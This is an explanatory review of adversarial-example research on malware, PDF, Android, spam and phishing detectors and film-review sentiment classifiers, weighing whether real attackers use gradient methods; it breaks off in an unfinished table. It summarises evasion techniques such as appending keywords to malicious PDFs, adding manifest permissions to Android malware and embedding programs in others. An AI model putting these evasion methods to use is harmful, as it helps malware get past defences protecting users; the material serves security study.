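# Adversarial examples in malware detection and sentiment classification, and the incentives of real attackers

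## How malware detectors and sentiment classifiers work, and the image benchmark behind the research

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs. A researcher changes the pixels so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person, but a model that had recognised the object in it now gives a wrong answer. The idea is older than the work on images. A survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists studies of spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech recognition, video and much else.

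Two of the other targets are malware detectors, which decide whether a file is malicious software, and sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude. They are useful to compare because their likely attackers differ so much. Malware authors clearly want to evade detectors, but it is harder to say who would want a classifier to misread a film review.

### Scores and thresholds

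Both systems are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The trained model then computes a score for each new input, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. For instance, a neural network called MalConv outputs an estimated probability f(x) that a file x is malware. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), a file counts as malware if f(x) is at least 0.5 and as benign otherwise.

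A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for *EMBER2024*, a public benchmark of 3.2 million files. The detector caught 94.48% of the malicious test files at a threshold where 1% of the clean ones set off an alarm. At that rate, a company that scans a million clean files would get 10,000 false alarms, and many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. To reach that, the operator has to raise the threshold, which helps attackers because any score below it lets their file through.

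### Malware detectors

Static detection judges a file from its contents without running it. In one common design, the detector computes its score only from a list of the file's properties. In EMBER2024, a program converts each file into 2,568 numbers before any learning takes place. They record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, which of 76 strings or patterns appear, the header information Windows uses to load the program, and whether the digital signature looks odd (a self-signed certificate, for example). Another 88 track errors and warnings from software that tries to parse the file, since malware is often malformed.

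The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on files that people submit. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. A "correct" answer therefore means one that agrees with existing antivirus software, after vendors have had some time to update it.

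Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product had flagged at first, and tested their detector on these files mixed with 303,000 clean ones. They used a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test files but 0.5722 on this set. Some of the drop occurred because malicious files were rare in this set. But the detector scored 0.8992 when the same clean files were mixed with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, so neither rarity nor unfamiliar families seem enough to explain why the 6,315 files were so hard to catch. These scores don't show whether the people who wrote the malware had machine-learning detectors in mind.

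The other design skips the list and feeds the file's bytes directly to a neural network. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such network, MalConv, which can take in about two million bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but its size carries no meaning. Bytes 116 and 117 can be the letters "t" and "u" in text or, in code for ordinary PC processors, the instructions to jump if two values are equal and to jump if they are not. The network therefore learns a separate short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each byte value, so it doesn't have to treat 116 and 117 as similar just because the numbers are close.

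Byte-reading detectors have improved since. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) tested one built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It missed 245 of 17,211 malicious files and wrongly flagged 253 of 13,022 benign ones, an accuracy of 98.35%.

Accuracy of this kind shows that a model has found a difference between the two classes, but that difference need not be malice. Raff and colleagues found that detectors trained on publicly available data, where the benign files came from a clean installation of Windows, had learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". The 2026 detector has a milder version of the same problem. Among files whose bytes look almost random, as they do in compressed or encrypted data, it missed 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the clean files, presumably because randomness had been a good clue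 in training. An attacker can exploit clues like these by changing a file to remove the clue while keeping its function.

Dynamic analysis, the alternative to static detection, runs the file in a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) and records what the program does. It is slower and needs more computing power, and some malware can detect the sandbox and behave differently there.

### Sentiment classifiers

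Film reviews became a standard test for sentiment classifiers largely because reviewers often give a star rating, so nobody has to label the texts by hand. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, who pointed this out in *Thumbs up?*, collected 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews. They first had two graduate students each list words that ought to signal praise or scorn, and a program counted those words in the reviews. The two lists got 58% and 64% of reviews right, where guessing would get 50%. Classifiers trained on the reviews themselves reached between 72.8% and 82.9%, depending on the method and the features. Some of the useful clues were ones people would be unlikely to think of, such as question marks, which tend to signal a negative review, as in "What was the director thinking?"

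Later datasets are larger. The *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) contains 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing. Reviews with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 count as negative, and those with 7 or more count as positive. The labelled data excludes reviews in between. No film appears in both halves, so a model gains nothing by memorising titles and actors. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank labels individual phrases. According to *A New Approach for Measuring Sentiment Orientation based on Multi-Dimensional Vector Space* (2018), three judges labelled each of its 215,154 phrases, which come from 11,855 review texts.

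In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built and then attacked a sentiment classifier typical of its period. Its dictionary has 10,000 common words and one catch-all entry for the rest. Each word becomes an embedding of 128 numbers. The network processes the words in order, carrying some information forward from one to the next, then averages the results and outputs a probability for each of the two labels. It classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so a good part of what it had learned was specific to the training reviews.

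### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers have never agreed on exactly what the term "adversarial example" covers. In the narrow sense, it means an input that the model handled correctly until someone changed it slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) refers to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", or changes, to examples from a dataset. NIST still describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample.

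In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow, who coined the term, came to prefer this definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The input need not resemble an existing one, and the attack need not succeed. If only successful attacks counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could measure an improvement. The standard for a mistake is the correct answer, not what a person would say. Otherwise, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, adversarial examples for people would be impossible.

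The choice between the broad and narrow definitions matters a good deal for security. A spammer who composes an image from scratch to get past a filter has made an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because there was no original image to perturb. The same is true of malware that its author wrote from scratch to avoid detection. The broad definition fits these attackers better, and "perturbation" can still describe the special case in which an attacker alters an existing input.

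### The standard rules

Research on defences has mostly worked with the special case. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found much the same game in well over fifty papers and called its terms the standard rules. The attacker is handed a random input, may change it only within a small numerical distance, and wins if the model then gives a wrong label. In symbols, the attacker looks for

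$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the starting input, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length giving the change to each pixel. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the largest size allowed. "Arg max" means the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. Researchers repeat the search over many inputs and report how often the model errs. In practice the search is approximate, so a model that withstands one attack algorithm may fail against a better one.

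The subscript p selects the norm. The l0 norm is the number of entries that changed, and the l∞ norm (pronounced "l-infinity") is the size of the largest change. If an attacker leaves two pixels of a four-pixel image alone, brightens one by 3 and darkens the other by 1, the l0 norm of the perturbation is 2 and its l∞ norm is 3. An attacker can therefore change a few pixels drastically under a limit on l0, or all of them slightly under a limit on l∞.

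Images suit this game because an attacker can use calculus. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by ε in that direction, all in one step:

$$x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ∇ₓL is the gradient and sgn keeps only its sign, plus or minus. The stronger version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the permitted distance. All this works because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, the altered list of numbers is still a picture, and a small enough change leaves the right answer as it was. Even for images the distance is a rough stand-in for what people see. Gilmer and colleagues note that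 shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in every such norm.

The method is hard to apply to bytes and words because both are discrete. A program doesn't treat bytes 116 and 117 as similar, and replacing one value with another may stop the program working. With text, the gradient can indicate how to shift the 128 numbers that represent a word, but the shifted numbers will almost never match an actual word. Papernot and colleagues had to search the dictionary for the word whose embedding lay closest to the right direction. An attacker can instead use the l0 norm, which counts altered bytes or words, but the count is a poor measure of how much the program or text has changed. For example, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, in which case a model that changes its answer is correct.

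### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

The standard rules are one of many possible threat models, which describe an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. When an image classifier has a thousand classes, it matters whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label or any wrong label will do. A malware detector has only two labels, so the direction of the error matters more. Someone who writes malware wants the detector to label it benign, and has little use for getting a benign file labeled malicious.

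Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. NIST defends this strong assumption mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For example, an attacker might know which features a detector uses but not its parameters.

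Black-box attackers have two main options, query attacks and transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends the model many variants of an input and uses each answer to choose the next variant. This is harder when the model returns only a label instead of its score, though NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses white-box methods to create adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the real model. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

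Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector at the time of use, without touching the detector's training. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. An evasion attacker may be limited to invisible alterations, allowed to submit anything at all, or restricted to something in between. Malware usually falls under a payload constraint, meaning the file must still do its harmful job, however much else about it changes. If attackers must commit to a method first, defenders can collect samples of it and retrain, but under the standard rules the defender usually moves first and faces every later attack.

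There are three views on what attacks on malware detectors and sentiment classifiers show. The first is that evasion of machine-learning detectors is a real threat, because malware authors already profit from getting past defences. The second is that malware authors do have this motive, but have cheaper ways to act on it than the attacks researchers publish. The third is that an attack on a sentiment classifier is a way to test the model, and is useful whether or not anyone has a reason to carry it out.

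## The view that motivated attackers make malware evasion a real threat

People who regard malware evasion as a real threat point out that those who write malware for money make it only if their programs get past the detectors on victims' computers. Researchers had to imagine an attacker for most of the adversarial image examples, but malware authors were already evading detectors when that research began and would continue if it stopped.

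*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of a decade of attacks on machine learning, describes malware and online scams as "strongly motivated by a flourishing underground economy". Attackers have automated the production of new variants, so even unskilled people can launch attacks that are hard to spot. Defenders turned to machine learning to catch attacks they had never seen before, but Biggio and Roli argue that this gave attackers something new to exploit, and that "machine learning itself can be the weakest link in the security chain".

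Some critics of the field partly accept this view. Gilmer and colleagues think most papers on defences address no specific security concern, but they exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

### Spam filters

The argument took shape in research on spam. Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. For a new message x, the filter adds up the evidence:

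$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here xᵢ indicates whether word i is in the message. Words that are more common in spam raise the total, words that are more common in legitimate email lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to add words common in legitimate email and to break up words common in spam with punctuation.

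In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a game. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change, since a heavily altered email may no longer sell the product. The spammer's best strategy is to find the least damaging set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and to make them only if the loss is smaller than the gain from a delivered email. Suppose an email is 3 points over the threshold and the three most useful words would lower its total by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. The spammer needs to add all three, because the first two lower the total by only 2.4.

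Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. They scored each delivered spam email as 20 for the spammer and subtracted 1 for each added word. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails when nobody altered them, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

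They then built a filter that also considers the chance that each message is a disguised version of spam that the old filter would have caught. This filter missed only 93 spam emails when the spammer added words, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. But these tests favored the new filter, because it had the spammer's costs and the spammer was still playing against the old filter. When the researchers let the word-adding game run for many rounds, it never stabilized. The words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became signs of legitimate email again.

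In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) agreed that attackers have a motive and wrote that as classifiers spread, "the incentive for defeating them increases". But they objected that real spammers rarely have the perfect knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed. They asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones the filter blocked.

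Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for a version of the spam that passes the filter and differs from the ideal sales pitch in as few words as possible, without trying to reconstruct the filter. The search starts from a legitimate email that passes. The attacker makes it more like the spam one word at a time, keeping each change only if the result still passes, and also looks for single changes that can replace two others. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up a fixed weight for each word present, this method never changes more than twice the minimum number of words. The number of test messages also stays manageable in theory, growing as a polynomial in the number of features. They also proved that determining whether a particular word matters to such a filter at all can be computationally intractable (NP-complete). A spammer can therefore find a nearly optimal disguise even if much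 of the filter remains unknown to them.

In practice, the method required many messages. The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives medians for two of the lists.

| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
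| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

The medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy, another way to set the word weights. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and say that knowledge of email could cut the number of messages considerably. They leave open whether what a spammer learns would still work after the filter's owner retrains it.

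### Gradient attacks on PDF detectors

These filters are linear, so each word has a fixed weight whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and for a while some researchers hoped this would make evasion much harder. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli attribute this result to the use of an attack suited to linear models, and say a fair test needed one designed for nonlinear models.

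Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, supplied one, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. PDF files can carry scripts and even whole programs, and keywords in the file identify the objects inside it. The detectors in this study counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Deleting an object can corrupt the file, but the format makes it easy to append new ones. The attacker therefore looks for

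$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, x^0)\le d_{max},\;\; x^0 \le x$$

where x⁰ is the list of keyword counts in the original file and g is the detector's score, which is negative for files it considers benign. The distance d is the total number of added keywords, and the last condition says that counts can only go up. The search follows the gradient of g downhill. It looks much like the search under the standard rules for images, but the limit means something else. For images, it stands for what a person would fail to notice, and here it stands for the work an attacker is willing to do.

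The attacker also has no reason to stop as soon as the score drops below zero, because the defender could catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli therefore call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as close as possible to the original. They trace it to the 2014 work on images by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that would alter a neural network's answer because they wanted to understand what such networks had learned. That is a sensible way to study how stable a model is, but to test its security, Biggio and Roli recommend limiting how much the attacker can change the input, letting the attacker push the score as far as that limit allows, and plotting the error rate as the limit increases.

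Biggio and colleagues did this with 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the benign ones. A linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. A nonlinear one took more keywords to evade, and neural networks took more still. But the networks seemed resistant partly because their scores were nearly flat for many malicious files, which left the search without a useful gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that rewarded similarity to known benign files, many more files evaded detection. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 review of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this line of work with the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable.

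The study also tested a transfer attack, which used a substitute model trained on just 100 files and the target detector's outputs for them. Files altered using this model evaded the detector only slightly less often than files altered with full knowledge of it. This is the strongest evidence in the early work that attackers can succeed without inside information. However, the attacker still knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of model it was, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data.

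### Android malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) applied the newer image methods to malware. They used DREBIN, a dataset of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera or contains a particular network address. The average app has only 48 of these features. The researchers knew of no mature, publicly available malware detector based on neural networks, so they trained their own. Their preferred design, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, missed about 7% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 3% of the benign apps.

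The attack changes one feature at a time. Let F₀(X) be the network's estimated probability that an app with features X is benign. The attacker computes how fast this probability would rise with each feature that the app lacks, and picks the steepest:

$$j^* = \underset{j\in I,\; X_j=0}{\arg\max}\; \frac{\partial F_0(X)}{\partial X_j}$$

The set I contains the features that the attacker can add without interfering with the app. The attacker switches feature j* from 0 to 1, recomputes the gradient for the altered app and repeats. Recomputing matters because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a yes-or-no feature can only change from 0 to 1 in a single step. The search ends when the network labels the app benign, when no remaining feature would help, or after 20 additions.

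Grosse and colleagues never removed features, because deleting a permission or a piece of code could disable the app's malicious function. They also added features only to the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares its components and the permissions it wants. An extra declaration takes one line and doesn't change the code, though these precautions may not guarantee a working program. An l∞ limit would be useless because every change has size 1, so they limited the number of changes to 20. An average app with 20 extra features still has an unremarkable number of them.

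The success rate is the share of malware that the network caught before the attack and missed afterwards. The 2016 preprint puts it at up to 85% in the introduction, about 60% to 80% in the discussion, and 35% to 84% in the full results, which cover more than thirty networks. The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), reports 63% to 69%, depending on how much malware each training batch contained. This range is the better one to quote because it covers only the design that Grosse and colleagues thought detected malware best. In the preprint, the attack added about 14 features on average against networks of this design.

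The conference version also shows that the attack was repetitive, using just 89 different features across all the malware. Against two of the three networks, it gave more than 80% of the malicious apps permission to change audio settings. So an attacker might need the gradient only once, to find a short list of additions that work on most apps. The repetition might also help a defender who collected some of the altered apps.

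### Defences for the Android detector

The researchers first tried giving the network fewer features, hoping to leave the attacker fewer to exploit. This mostly made the network easier to attack. When they trained it only on manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as high as 99%. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the decision, and in this case the attacker could add any of the remaining features.

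Distillation worked better. It trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities instead of plain labels, which tends to make the second less sensitive to small changes. The attack's success rate fell to 38.5% in the best case, but the second network missed considerably more ordinary malware. An earlier study on images had used distillation to cut the rate to around 5%, but Biggio and Roli report that attackers with a substitute model could later get around the defense.

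The results are hard to interpret for adversarial training, in which the network also learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. For one network, Grosse and colleagues report that adding 100 such examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, while adding 250 raised it to 79%. But their main results give 63% for what appears to be the same network before this training. If 63% is the right starting point, adversarial training made the network slightly worse. For another network, the rate moved from 69% to 68%. The conference version adds that the method protects only against the kinds of change seen in training, and that the tests didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

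### What the argument depends on

Grosse and colleagues concluded that these attacks are "a real threat in security critical domains such as malware detection". On this view, attackers already have a motive, and the experiments show how they could succeed. Detectors that do well in ordinary tests miss most malware after a handful of additions, and the defences tried so far help only a little. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should simulate such attacks before they release a detector.

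This reasoning assumes that the detectors in use rely on the kind of learned models that researchers attack. Biggio and Roli reported in 2017 that security systems had widely adopted machine learning over the previous decade, but the researchers in the Android study had to build their own target. The type of detector also matters. In Biggio and Roli's example, inserting code that never runs does not fool a detector that watches what a program does.

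Attackers must also be able to learn enough about the model. The Android attack is white-box, but the spam and PDF studies show that yes-or-no answers can be enough if the attacker knows or can guess which features matter. Biggio and Roli think even attacks that researchers call black-box require some such knowledge, since an attacker with no idea what the detector measures wouldn't know what to change.

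Finally, the attacker must have no easier way to reach the same goal. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game can only alter the words of an email or send it as it is. In 2005, real spammers began putting the whole message inside a picture, where a text filter couldn't read it. After filters began extracting text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise. Biggio and Roli cite these pictures as part of the arms race, but putting text in a picture requires no gradient, no substitute model and no knowledge of any word's weight. They also warn that real attackers may not have the goals that researchers give them in these games, and suggest checking the games against real attacks.

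## The view that real attackers have cheaper means

Some researchers think most real attackers behave like the spammers who hid their messages in pictures. These researchers accept that attackers have a motive to evade detectors, but doubt that many would choose the methods in research papers.

Gilmer and colleagues made this case in 2018, when most work on defences followed the standard rules. They asked researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to name at least one real system whose attackers would have to follow those rules.

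### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups, which they call action spaces, according to what the attackers can submit to the model. The groups run roughly from the most restricted attackers to the least.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect at all.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers will put up with it.
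- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that seems genuine to a person, such as a television advert containing a hidden command for a voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content or does a certain job. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run. For malware, this is the payload constraint.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

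Gilmer and colleagues found plausible examples for every group except the first. Subtle changes can help attackers deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one, or start from a different input.

The standard rules come closest to this first group, but the examples that papers gave to justify them were weak. In one common example, an attacker alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. In another example, printed glasses make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone with permission to enter a building. If a guard is also watching, the intruder would do better with a disguise that fools both the guard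 and the camera.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a check on the standard rules, which they call the test set attack. The attacker receives a random input, changes nothing and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Against a model that errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, this works 5% of the time. Many published defences raise this error rate, which makes the attack more successful. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter for security.

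The attack becomes more serious when attackers can choose their inputs and keep trying. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog, including a photo of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These users presumably had no machine learning expertise, and they made no effort to keep their changes small.

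A model that does well under the standard rules can fail badly against this kind of attacker. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken that defence under the l∞ rules it was built for. When the researchers changed only the background of each image and left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, and the model made a mistake after a median of 6 tries. This method used no information about the model's design or training.

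### Why malware doesn't fit the standard rules

Malware authors write their own programs and can change any part of them, as long as the programs still do their job. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that these authors would only edit a random malicious file, let alone change only a few of the features that the defender measures. Sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part of a virus and randomise the routine that decrypts it.

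Gilmer and colleagues also apply this criticism to the Android study's defences. A real malware author doesn't have to keep to that study's limit of 20 added features. The attack results still hold, because a detector that fails against an attacker limited to 20 additions will also fail against one with more freedom. The criticism is more damaging to the defences, because a detector that withstands the restricted attacker may still fail against a real one.

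They also argue that because statistical detectors make mistakes, companies often assume a motivated attacker could fool them, and deploy them where attackers have "weak economic incentives" to try. For example, a detector might look for known malware families that unsophisticated attackers use. It might also sort malware that has already succeeded and send each file to the right expert, in which case the malware's author has little to gain from confusing it. Even an imperfect detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

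Gilmer and colleagues call these scenarios sketches and don't claim to know all the facts about the systems involved. Their point also doesn't apply to antivirus software on a victim's computer, because the malware's author needs to get past the detector.

The table compares the image benchmark with the other two settings. The last column describes research experiments because it is unclear who the real attackers would be.

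| | Image benchmark | Malware | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A random image from a dataset | Any program, including a new one | An existing review |
| Permitted change | A small numerical distance | Anything that keeps the harmful function working | Usually a few words, without changing the opinion |
| Judge of success | The model's label, compared with the correct one | The detector, and then the victim's computer, where the program must run | The model's label, and a reader who can tell whether the opinion has changed |
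| Access to the model | Often complete | Often a copy of the product, if the vendor sells it to the public | Complete in the experiment by Papernot and colleagues |
| Repeated play | No, the defender commits to one model | Yes, both sides keep adapting | No |

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Gilmer and colleagues mostly reasoned about what attackers would do, while *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of what they actually do. Its authors include university researchers and staff of security and technology companies, and they presented it at the SaTML conference in 2023.

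They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports about AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then looked at a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and other information. The company's detector combines several image classifiers that identify logos, compare the page's appearance with real sites and look for login forms. When the detector's result is uncertain, it passes the page to a human analyst. It passed on 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

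The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some combined several. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

Many of these pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no clear evidence that attackers made them with the gradient methods in research papers. They admit that they can't rule those methods out, because a page doesn't show how the attacker chose the changes, and the only way to be certain would be to ask. They end by saying that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", and that nobody can yet prove it.

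Another problem is that the sample included only pages that had left the detector uncertain. If an attack made the detector confident that a page was harmless, no analyst would have seen it. As Biggio and Roli point out, a sensible attacker would push the score well past the threshold, so this search was least likely to find the most successful gradient attacks.

### Facebook's spam defences

A spammer on Facebook has to get past much more than a content classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers of defence.

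The first layer looks for scripts and bots, which makes it hard to send the system many test inputs in a short time. The second checks whether the sender has a right to post, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The third looks at behaviour, such as how quickly an account acts and whom it contacts. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and Facebook gets the most use there from the deep-learning classifiers that researchers typically attack.

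The layers also share information. For instance, Facebook can lower the posting limit of an account that looks slightly suspicious. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. This makes a query attack much harder, because the attacker learns little from each attempt.

Spammers can't easily avoid the first three layers by posting less. Each post earns very little on average, so they need to send a lot of them, which makes them look different from ordinary users. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal person is harder to catch, but seldom earns enough to justify the effort. This reasoning applies less well to malware, where a single infection can bring in a large ransom.

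### Two contests

Contests give a better idea of how much work an evasion takes. In 2021, entrants in an anti-phishing contest had 42 days to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The altered pages had to look the same in a browser. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and entrants needed to bring it below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, so the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used.

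| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 42 |

The winning team used the fewest queries, but it had two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who submitted their final pages on the last day. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The Kaspersky team had considered building a substitute model, which takes many queries, but won through detailed knowledge of HTML, the language used to write web pages. They also knew from the public leaderboard what score they had to beat. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack takes.

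The fourth team's result complicates the argument that relying on expertise takes fewer resources than relying on computation. Apruzzese and colleagues think this team automated its attack and probably needed little human effort. If queries are free and each one returns a score, an automated search may take the fewest resources. Spammers on Facebook have neither advantage, but some other attackers might.

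A 2020 malware contest had a similar outcome. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get them past a set of machine-learning detectors while keeping them working. The best defence stopped 77% of the altered files submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program, a well-known technique that needs no gradient.

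### What researchers count as a cost

Apruzzese and colleagues also checked whether researchers consider the resources that attacks require. Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against such attacks. Of these 88, 63% used image data, only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

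More than half of the papers measured cost, usually as the number of queries or the loss of accuracy. Apruzzese and colleagues single out three that priced an attack in money. One reported that the projectors needed to mislead an object detector started at a few hundred dollars. The other two found that the necessary queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. These prices leave out the attacker's time, which, judging from the contests, can be the larger expense.

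People who build detectors for a living make the same complaint. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, wrote in an online discussion in 2022 that the hard part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious pattern in common, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

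Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, replied that the research was meant to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read raw bytes, are much less secure than others, and was never meant to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides have a point but are talking about different attackers. Companies worry most about attacks in bulk, while the attacker in many papers is subtler.

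### Would the attack get attackers what they want?

Some attacks on machine learning are regarded as real-world cases. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight of them, taken mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Edward Raff also led the work on MalConv. In four cases, he and his coauthors doubted that the attack would achieve a real attacker's goal.

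| Case | Doubt about the goal? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
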